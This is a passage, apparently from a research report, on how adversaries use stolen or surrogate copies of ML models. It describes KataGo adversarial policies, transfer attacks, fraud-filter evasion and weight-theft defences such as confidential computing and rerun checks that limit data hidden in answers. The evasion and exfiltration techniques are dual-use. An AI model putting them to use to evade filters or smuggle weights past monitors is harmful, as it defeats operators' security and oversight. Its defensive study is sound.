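The accuracy an adversary needs also depends on how much a wrong guess loses. If a correct guess gains 1 point and a wrong one loses L, the adversary gains on average only if the copy's accuracy p is greater than L / (1 + L). A copy that is right 90% of the time breaks even when a wrong guess loses nine times as much as a correct one gains.

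### Searching with an imperfect copy

In the earlier example, the thief's copy of the fraud classifier lacks the bank's rescaling of the third feature. The bank blocks any payment with z of about 0.847 or more, and for a payment whose third feature is 1.0, the missing step adds 0.1 to z. If a fraudster adjusts such a payment's other features until the copy gives 0.84, the bank computes 0.94 and blocks it. If the fraudster continues until the copy gives 0.70, the bank computes 0.80 and the payment goes through.

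The fraudster doesn't have to know what is wrong with the copy, as long as the margin is larger than the copy's error. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) similarly notes that inputs that only just fool a surrogate may rarely fool the real classifier. But leaving a margin may mean the fraudster has to settle for a smaller payment.

### Beating a frozen Go program

The clearest demonstration of both gains comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches ahead from the most promising moves. "Visits" measure how much it searches before each move.

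Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, itself a Go program, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They point out that anyone who can run a copy of a model deployed with static weights has this kind of access.

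The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained another adversary against the patched version. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

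| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it has learned the weaknesses of this one opponent, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

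In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is the most that an opponent who knows it can gain beyond the result of perfect play on both sides. In the guessing game, a fixed rule has an exploitability of 1 and a fair coin has 0. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, but the adversary's win rate shows that KataGo's is very high.

Predicting the opponent accurately sometimes mattered a lot. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary that exploited passing won 88% of games when it predicted each reply by running KataGo's full search, but only 15% when it assumed that KataGo did not search. The adversary that captured rings did equally well with either method against KataGo with up to 128 visits, so a rougher prediction was enough to exploit that weakness.

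### Using the weakness without the copy

Wang and colleagues trained the ring-capturing adversary only against KataGo, but also played it against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, did far better after studying the adversary's games, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. Several other programs share the weakness that a copy of KataGo had revealed. Players have since exploited it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so they beat it without a copy of its weights.

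### Later defences of Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version with 32 visits. After further training against the new versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the architecture was causing the vulnerability. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

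| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary with the 91% win rate used a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recapturing. The other adversaries still captured rings. Against the program from the nine rounds, a further adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

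Training a program against a known adversary stopped that adversary every time and required few resources. It failed against anyone who could run the new version and train against it, usually with far less computation than the defended program had needed. So an attack developed on an outdated copy might no longer work, but an adversary with a current copy can look for another attack.

### Attacks that transfer from a surrogate

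Many adversaries have only a surrogate. They alter an input until the surrogate gives a wrong answer, send it to the target and hope that the attack transfers. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) recommends training the surrogate on labels the target assigns, where possible.

Early work showed that an adversary can use an imperfect copy to craft inputs that the original model misclassifies. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes surrogates with over 100,000 weights trained from only 2,000 labels. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow sent 800 queries to classification services from Amazon and Google. Amazon's service then misclassified 96.19% of the inputs crafted on their surrogates, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

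*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies two main factors that affect whether an attack built on a surrogate model also works on the target: how vulnerable the target is to altered inputs in general, and how complex the surrogate is. A high success rate may therefore be due more to the target's vulnerability than to how closely the surrogate copies it.

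Newer studies show that knowing more about the model helps the adversary. *NetGuise* (2026) tests a system that disguises internet traffic to get it past a censor's classifier. The system succeeded in 89.2% to 93.9% of cases against the exact model used to design the disguise. Its success rate was 5.8% to 14.4% lower against independently trained models with the same architecture. Even an exact copy didn't guarantee success, because some traffic was hard to disguise.

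*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a similar gap for speech recognition. The surrogate was trained on the same data as the target and differed only in its random seed, but attacks made with it were weaker than attacks made with the target's own weights.

The largest recent comparison tested deepfake detectors, which classify pictures as real or fake. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors with six architectures, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training images. They altered 2,000 fake pictures to fool each detector in turn, using two attack methods, and tested every altered picture on all the other detectors. On average, those detectors classified only 7.2% of the fakes as real with one method and 19.5% with the other.

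Attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate resembled the target, but which similarity helped most depended on the attack method. With the first method, sharing the exact architecture raised the success rate by 22.3 percentage points. With the second, sharing the type of pre-training raised it by 21.3 points and sharing the training data by 19.0, so leaked training data can help an attacker considerably.

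Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, also found that attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and mostly failed otherwise. They trained 72 image classifiers on three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and ran almost 13,000 tests, varying the architecture, the search engine that supplied the pictures and the balance between the two classes.

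A poor surrogate may even be worse than none. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks calculated on a surrogate with crude changes that don't require a model, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black box. The crude changes worked better in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the surrogate and target had different architectures.

### The best surrogate is not always the closest copy

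A less faithful surrogate can produce attacks that transfer better. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that attacks made on a model whose training the researchers had stopped early transferred better than attacks made on fully trained models with the target's own architecture.

A fully trained model's output may change sharply with tiny changes in the input, in ways peculiar to that model. An attack developed on it can exploit those peculiarities and so fail on other models. A smoother surrogate leads the attacker towards input changes that affect many models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that both the surrogate's smoothness and its similarity to the target correlate strongly with the attack's success against the target.

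This applies only to attackers without the target's weights. An attacker with an exact copy can exploit the target's peculiarities directly.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested nine attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models, some of which had been trained to resist altered inputs. The attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target had both been trained this way or when neither had.

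Attacks built on undefended surrogate models lowered the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers by 49.2 percentage points more than attacks built on the best defended surrogate. When the classifiers were defended, attacks built on even the weakest defended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than attacks built on the undefended ones.

Choosing an attack is like playing matching pennies, with the attacker trying to match the defender's choice. Fenaux and colleagues compare a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first. They conclude that revealing only whether a model has a defence can make it less secure, and that a secret mixture of defences can help. An adversary with an exact copy always moves second, because they can examine the model before choosing an attack.

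### Fidelity on the inputs that matter

A copy with high average fidelity can still fail badly in a search. Suppose a fraudster can vary a payment in 10,000 ways, of which the bank would pass 50. The copy agrees with the bank on 99% of the variations, but it passes 90 that the bank would block and blocks 10 that the bank would pass. The bank would therefore block 90 of the 130 payments that the copy passes.

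| | Bank passes | Bank blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy passes | 40 | 90 |
| Copy blocks | 10 | 9,860 |

The fraudster picks from the 130 payments that the copy passes, and only 40 get through at the bank. Although the copy's fidelity is 99%, the fraudster's success rate is only 31%, because the search finds the copy's mistakes as well as the real weaknesses. The problem is worse with altered inputs. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the copies agreed far less often on adversarial pictures than on ordinary ones.

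Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that for this reason researchers have exaggerated the threat. Earlier studies reported that roughly 30% to 70% of altered inputs transferred, but an attacker wants to know whether one particular input will work. They give the example of a traveller who wants to get past an airport's face recognition, and who would probably stay at home even with an 80% chance of success. By the formula from the guessing game, the attempt is worthwhile only if the harm from being detected is less than four times the benefit of success.

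Katzir and Elovici tested an adversary who knew everything about the target except its random initial weights. They trained one surrogate and 100 targets to recognize handwritten digits, then made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 pictures. On average, an altered picture that fooled the surrogate fooled only 8% of the targets. With CIFAR-10 photographs, the figure was 36%.

Two surrogates that differed only in their initial weights were used to make matching sets of altered photographs. When pictures that fooled no target were excluded, the two sets gave the same result only 27% of the time. Whether a particular picture succeeded therefore depended heavily on the surrogate's random initial weights.

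The experiment probably understates what an attacker could do, because its method produces pictures that lie just across the surrogate's boundary between two classes. Such pictures should transfer worst, and an attacker who pushed them further past the boundary would probably do better. But the basic objection holds, since an attacker needs the target's own weights to know where its boundary is.

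Many attackers need only one input that works. In the payment example, a random variation has a 0.5% chance of getting through, compared with 31% for one on the copy's list. Three attempts from the list would give the fraudster a 67% chance of at least one success. A spammer who loses nothing when a filter stops a message can make far more than three attempts.

Repeated attempts could raise an attacker's success rate. Mamede and colleagues counted a fake as successful if any combination of surrogate and attack method produced a version that fooled the target, excluding surrogates with the target's architecture or full set of training fakes. On average, 64.5% of the fakes succeeded, compared with 7% to 20% for a typical single surrogate. But the attacker would not know in advance which version worked and might have to submit 60 to 80 versions of each picture. An operator could notice that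 many submissions, so the attacker would lose much of the secrecy that made the copy attractive.

### Two security filters in 2019

Security researchers have used copies to evade commercial filters. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes two well-known cases from 2019.

Proofpoint sells software that protects companies' email. According to the vulnerability notice quoted in Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an attacker could use the scores Proofpoint put in email headers to build a "copy-cat" of its classifier, then learn from the copy how to write malicious emails that receive better scores. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a page based on the ATLAS record, says that researchers at Silent Break Security did this and got their emails past the live system. Proofpoint replied that the research concerned one spam-detection engine, which customers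 commonly use together with another scoring service.

In the other case, researchers at Skylight Cyber analysed the model inside Cylance's antivirus product instead of training a surrogate. They found a bypass that worked for all ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 and for almost 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. As with the NeuralHash collisions, outsiders could do this because the model was on customers' own machines.

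Cylance began sending out a patch automatically in July 2019. CERT, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that it was unclear whether the patch would stop all similar methods. It recommended additional layers of detection, since malware that gets past one model may not get past another.

ATLAS classifies both cases as exercises. The evasions worked on real products, but the records don't describe criminals using them. PromptRiskDB also lists an exercise in which researchers altered malicious files to fool a proxy model, and most of the files then evaded the real antimalware model.

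### Fraud, trading and military systems

Banks, traders and armed forces face opponents who would want to know their models' decisions in advance. There is less published evidence of attacks on these models than of attacks on image classifiers or Go-playing programs.

Most research on attacking fraud detectors uses simulated attacks. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), a review, found few studies of attacks on these systems. One of them, by Carminati and colleagues, designs its attacks against a stand-in model. *FRAUDability* (2023) assumes an attacker who knows the bank's features and learning method but doesn't have the model's weights or training data. The attacker trains a stand-in detector on other data and uses it to plan the fraud.

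*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) argues that real criminals probably could not do this. Surrogate attacks usually require labelled transactions, which are so hard to get that these attacks are "extremely hard to apply". Fraudsters also have a limited number of stolen cards and want to find a working pattern quickly, so they can tolerate few failures. But they can choose many details of a payment freely, whereas an attacker of an image classifier must keep the picture recognizable.

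A leak of labelled payments, like the bank contractor's leak in the earlier example, would remove the main obstacle. But this is an argument, not a report of an actual crime.

The case that a copy would help an adversary in trading also rests on argument rather than experiments. Someone with a copy of a fund's trading program could work out how far a share's price must fall before the program buys it, and buy first. They would also need the program's inputs. Market prices are public, but the fund's holdings and private data are not. Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in automated trading or autonomous vehicles, but their experiments covered only Go.

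The military argument combines the guessing game with the leak routes described earlier. If a drone always turns the same way when it meets a particular threat, an opponent who has captured one and extracted its model can prepare for the turn. This example is also inferred from how static models behave, not drawn from an observed event.

Military opponents are also more like Katzir and Elovici's traveller than a spammer, because they may get only one attempt, and a wrong prediction could harm them far more than a right one would help. A surrogate that is right 80% of the time may be useless to them. They would want the actual weights of the version in service on the drone, and a good idea of what its sensors will detect.

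## Which defences keep a copy from being made, or make it less useful?

An operator can try to keep the weights and training data from leaking, or can run the service so that a copy predicts its outputs less accurately. Keeping the weights from leaking matters most, because most measures that make a copy less useful work against surrogates but do little against an adversary who has the weights.

### Five security levels

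RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels, one for each of its five levels of attacker. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of that level, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | amateurs | access logs, two-step login, a professional data centre |
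| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets | weights kept only on servers, encryption keys stored separately, monitoring of every copy |
| 3 | criminal groups and insiders | few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | most operations by leading state hackers | limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
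| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights on a fully isolated network except when serving customers, eight layers |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. In the Meta and Mistral leaks, the weights got out through people with permission to use them, so a developer worried about a similar leak would need at least level 3.

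In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 could not yet be achieved. It would require devices that nobody had developed, and probably help from national security agencies. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that made the theft a top priority.

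Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. RAND wrote in 2024 that several AI companies had published policies promising security in proportion to a model's risks, but without concrete plans yet. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated, without inspecting the companies, that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting design knowledge. Level 2 requires external reviews, so customers could ask a company that claims this level to show them one.

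### Fewer people and fewer copies

Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 63% if 1,000 people have access and 3% if 30 do.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests letting employees work with the weights only through software that lets them run and test the model but makes the file hard to copy. It also warns that a thief can ignore these precautions if a less protected copy exists elsewhere, such as at a supplier.

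To protect design knowledge, which employees carry in their heads, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving each person only the part they need (compartmentalization). At the two highest levels, this could include restricting researchers' travel and communication. They suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its design knowledge. Putting the weights first would also be sensible against someone who wants to predict a model's outputs.

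### Confidential computing

A developer who rents servers normally has to trust the company that owns them. The company hosting the bank's fraud classifier, for example, could copy the weights from its machines' memory.

Confidential computing is meant to keep a model's weights from being copied off the server that runs it. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the server's owner and operating system never receive. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report on what hardware and software are running, and the developer can refuse to release the weights until it has verified this report.

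RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. By September 2025, Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered it with Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). But those chips do not encrypt their own memory or the direct links between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt both, protecting the weights in memory and in transit.

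Researchers have since broken several of these protections. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs physical access to place a device between the processor and its memory, which records the encrypted data passing between them.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), processors can encrypt terabytes of memory quickly only by a method that always turns the same data into the same ciphertext. An attacker who learns which ciphertext stands for zero can recognize every later zero in the recordings, and gradually build a dictionary of what other ciphertexts stand for.

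The team extracted keys that sign attestations, in some cases from fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that such keys also compromise Nvidia's system, because an attacker can run AI programs without any protection. A dishonest host could then presumably present a false attestation and receive the weights on an ordinary machine, where it can read them.

Intel said in its notice on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), that its technology is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, so the developer must still trust the cloud provider to guard the building. Confidential computing is still useful because far fewer people can open a server unnoticed than can log in to it as an administrator.

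Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) announced a flaw in five generations of AMD processors. The flaw lets a server's operator interfere with a protected program without reading its memory. Later that year, The Hacker News (2026) reported two more attacks on AMD servers, Mior and Skyfall. Both require control of the hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines. A hosting company already has that control. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August and planned further updates for November and December. In September another attack, DDRop, broke both Intel's and AMD's systems.

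More flaws may well turn up, particularly in Nvidia's part of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes that part as proprietary, highly complex and difficult for researchers to inspect.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A developer can also slow a theft down by limiting how much data leaves the servers. A file of S bytes contains 8 · S bits, so over a connection that carries R bits per second it takes

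time = 8 · S / R

A terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to transfer out at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading model, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Model with 7 billion weights, 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| Low-rank fine-tuning files, 100 megabytes | under 1 second | 13 minutes |

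The limit gives a developer three months to notice the theft of a very large model, but hardly protects small ones.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits on outgoing data. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to live with, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because services differ in size. If a token takes up four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, which is enough for some 600 customers who each receive 50 tokens per second. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day needs an average of 93 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could take 1,000 gigabytes in a day.

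### Checking answers against a trusted copy

An intruder who controls the server could use this traffic by hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues designed a system in November 2025 that limits how much information such answers can carry. It works in three steps:

1. The service logs every input, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server reruns a random selection of the requests with the same weights and seeds. At each position, it works out which tokens an honest server could have produced, allowing for rounding.
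3. The security team investigates answers with tokens that the rerun can't explain.

The rerun takes much less time than writing the answer did, because a model has to write tokens one after another but can check all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

If the trusted server accepts only one token at a position, an intruder has no choice there and can't use that position to send anything. If it accepts two, the choice between them can carry one bit. In general, an answer that passes the check can carry at most

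log₂ |A₁| + log₂ |A₂| + … + log₂ |A_n| bits

where |A_t| is the number of tokens that the server accepts at position t. Take an answer of 100 tokens in which rounding leaves two candidates at two positions and one everywhere else. It can carry at most 2 bits. With a free choice among 100,000 tokens at every position, it could carry 1,661.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, checked answers could carry less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked answers could. Smuggling out a terabyte would then take a thief more than 200 days instead of one. This is the worst case, so a real theft would probably take longer.

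The summary gives the false-alarm rate as 10⁻², but the list of results gives it as 10⁻² percent. At the higher rate, the security team would have to investigate a hundred times as many harmless answers.

The trusted server can rerun a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If one answer in 100 contains hidden data and the check always recognizes it, checking 300 answers has a 95% chance of catching at least one that does. This works only if the intruder can't guess which answers the server will pick.

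The limit holds only if the checking server and the logs are secure and the intruder has no other way to get the weights out. Someone who copies the weights to a laptop or carries off a disk avoids the check entirely. The check also doesn't stop an adversary from training a surrogate on the model's genuine answers.

### Replacing the model

These measures only delay some thefts, but a delay is more useful if the operator replaces the model in the meantime. If a new version comes out every 90 days, a thief who needs 93 days to copy a terabyte will never have the current version. A thief who takes the whole file at once on a random day will have the current version for 45 days on average.

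An outdated copy still predicts many answers, as Cacioli's comparison of model versions showed. An update makes the copy less useful only if it changes the model's behaviour on the inputs the attacker cares about, but it doesn't have to improve accuracy. Retraining a classifier with a new random seed is enough to change many of the mistakes an attacker wants to know.

Changing the deployed model frequently fails as a defence against an intruder who still has access when the new version arrives. If the update is a small low-rank correction to weights the intruder already has, they can copy it out in minutes, even over a slow connection. Frequent changes also annoy customers who rely on the model behaving consistently, and retraining a leading model just to change its mistakes would be far too expensive.

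### Secret seeds

Keeping seeds secret costs an operator almost nothing. An adversary with the weights then knows only the odds of each answer.

Secrecy gives no protection at temperature zero and little when one answer is much more likely than the others, as with the insurance claim that the copy rejected in 95% of its answers.

The seeds must also be hard to guess. If a service used only 1,000 different seeds, someone with an exact copy could try each one until the copy reproduced an answer they had already seen.

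### Choosing among models at random

An operator could train several equally accurate models and let chance decide which one handles each request. Suppose there are five, and any two disagree on 16% of inputs, like the ImageNet classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues. An adversary with one of them predicts perfectly when that model handles the request and is right 84% of the time otherwise, so the copy's overall fidelity is

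0.2 · 100% + 0.8 · 84% = 87%

That is a modest loss for the adversary, and the operator has to train and run five models to cause it. A thief who gets into the server will probably find all five and can then calculate how often each answer will occur, just as they can with a secret seed.

An attacker can also use these averages to find an input that works whatever the random choice is. Suppose the bank tries to confuse fraudsters by multiplying the third feature of each payment by 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4, chosen at random. It blocks a payment if z is about 0.847 or more. A fraudster with the weights knows the three factors but not which one the bank will use. The fraudster starts with the payment from the earlier examples, which has a third feature of 1.0, and lowers its first feature step by step.

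| First feature | z with factor 1.0 | z with factor 1.2 | z with factor 1.4 | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 67% |
| 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 100% |

The last payment always passes, and the fraudster never had to predict a single random choice.

Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the input x that maximizes

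the average of success(x, r) over all random choices r

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. If there are too many possible choices to try them all, the attacker can estimate the average from a sample. With 100 random draws, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

Randomness protects a system when no single input works against every choice the system might make, as with the fair coin in matching pennies. Even then, it protects better against someone with one attempt, like the traveller at the airport, than against a fraudster who can try several payments.

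### Secret preprocessing

An operator can make one secret choice and keep it, instead of making a new random choice for every request. For example, the operator might cut every picture into blocks, shuffle them in a secret order, which serves as the key, and train the classifier on the shuffled pictures. A thief who had the weights but not the key would give the model unshuffled pictures and get useless answers. With 64 blocks, there are about 10^89 possible orders, far too many to try, whereas a thief could easily try all six orders of the bank's three features.

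For language models, RAND suggests a similar defence at level 2, in which the operator puts a secret text in front of every customer's prompt. The operator can easily change this text, whereas a classifier trained on shuffled pictures would need retraining for each new key. RAND also warns that the effectiveness of many AI-specific defences is very uncertain.

A key helps only if the thief doesn't take it along with the weights. The service needs both for every request, so they are often on the same machine. A thief who steals only the weights may still be able to work out the key by sending a few inputs to the real service and comparing its replies with the copy's. If the bank showed its scores, the thief could learn from a single payment that its software multiplies the third feature by 1.2.

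### Coarser and spoiled answers

Returning less detail makes some kinds of copying much harder. For example, rounding the scores a network returns stops attacks that need very precise scores to calculate its weights.

Withholding probabilities does less against someone who trains a surrogate. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, trained surrogates of a CIFAR-10 classifier on its answers to 50,000 pictures. Surrogates that saw the probabilities of all ten classes were 81.4% accurate, and those that saw only the most likely label were 81.6% accurate. The target typically gave its top class a probability above 99.999%, so the other nine probabilities added almost no information. Withholding probabilities helps more with less confident models. When the researchers made the probabilities of a CIFAR-100 classifier less extreme, its surrogates became 4.7 percentage points more accurate.

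RAND's level 3 also limits how many requests a customer can make with one set of credentials. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude allegedly used about 24,000 accounts, so such a limit may only make copying more expensive, not prevent it.

Ullah and Khojasteh propose a method that spoils the probabilities instead of withholding them. The operator keeps a small model that stands in for the adversary's surrogate and uses it to calculate how much each class's probability would mislead a surrogate in training. The service then shifts its answers in the most misleading direction:

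new scores = log(original probabilities) + λ · Δ

where Δ is the list of shifts, one per class, and λ sets their strength. The usual formula turns these scores back into probabilities. For each input, the service reduces λ if necessary so that the most likely class stays in first place.

Suppose a picture could show a dog or a ship, and the target's score for "dog" is 2 higher than its score for "ship", which gives "dog" a probability of 88%. The shifts raise the score for "ship" relative to "dog" by 5 for each unit of λ. The method leaves "dog" a lead of at least 0.05 in a case like this, so λ can be at most (2 − 0.05) / 5 = 0.39. With λ at 0.39, the service still answers "dog", but with a probability of only 51%. A surrogate trained on this answer learns that the picture looks almost as much like a ship as a dog.

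At the strongest setting tested, agreement between surrogate and target fell from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100. The target's labels did not change, so customers who used only the labels were unaffected. Customers who needed the probabilities, such as a bank that blocks payments above a certain score, would get misleading values.

An adversary can avoid the damage by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the labels. Their surrogate is then as accurate as it would have been without the defence, so the operator could have protected the model equally well against this adversary by returning only labels. Ullah and Khojasteh also tested a version that sometimes lets the shifts change the label. With the full shift applied to a tenth of the inputs, label-only surrogates on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.1% accuracy, but the service became 7.9 points less accurate, which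 was almost as large a drop as the surrogates'.

The method assumes the adversary doesn't have the target's weights. An adversary with the weights can calculate the original probabilities and predict every label the service will return. The spoiled probabilities are harder to predict, because predicting them also requires the operator's small model and its settings.

In Ullah and Khojasteh's method, the same input always gets the same answer. If the method drew new random numbers for each query, an adversary could average out the noise by sending the same input many times.

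### When inspectors need the same answer twice

Secret seeds make a service harder to audit. Suppose a customer complains about advice from a bank's chatbot, and a regulator wants to know whether the approved model gave it. The regulator can rerun the request and compare every token if they have the weights, the full input, the seed and repeatable arithmetic. Without the seed, they can only calculate how likely the model was to give that answer.

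Repeatable arithmetic also makes output verification stronger. If rounding never changed a token, the trusted server would accept only one token at each position, so an intruder could not hide information in the choice of tokens. But the batch-invariant programs that make this possible also help a thief who has the weights to predict the model's outputs.

Rounding noise hid little in the Feynman experiment, so an operator who removes it probably loses little protection. Secret seeds protect more, and an operator can keep them from the public while still letting inspectors check the answers.

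One option is to reveal each seed only after the answer:

1. Before a request arrives, the operator draws a new seed and publishes its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the seed.
2. The model uses the seed to produce its answer.
3. The operator later reveals the seed. An inspector checks that it matches the fingerprint and reruns the request.

The fingerprint stops the operator from later searching for a seed that produces a more convenient answer. Each request needs its own independent seed, because revealing a shared one would expose future answers.

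This would suit a bank that sends a random 5% of payments to a human reviewer. A fraudster with an exact copy of the system knows the odds but not which payments the reviewer will see. If the fraudster makes 20 fraudulent payments, there is a 64% chance that the reviewer will see at least one. At the end of the month, the bank can reveal the random seeds to show that it did not single out particular customers.

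The other option is to give the seeds only to auditors. In the system designed by Rinberg and colleagues, a trusted server reads them from a log. Keeping the seeds from outsiders also helps this check. Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits on how much information can be hidden if the recipient doesn't know the seed, though these proofs need further assumptions about the intruder.

Auditors who rerun requests also need a copy of the weights, and that copy can leak too. An operator can reduce this risk by having the auditors work on an isolated machine in its own data centre, but then the auditors have to trust that the machine holds the same model that customers use.

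In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation was correct, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. But Rinberg and colleagues report that producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. At 100 seconds per token, proving a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours.
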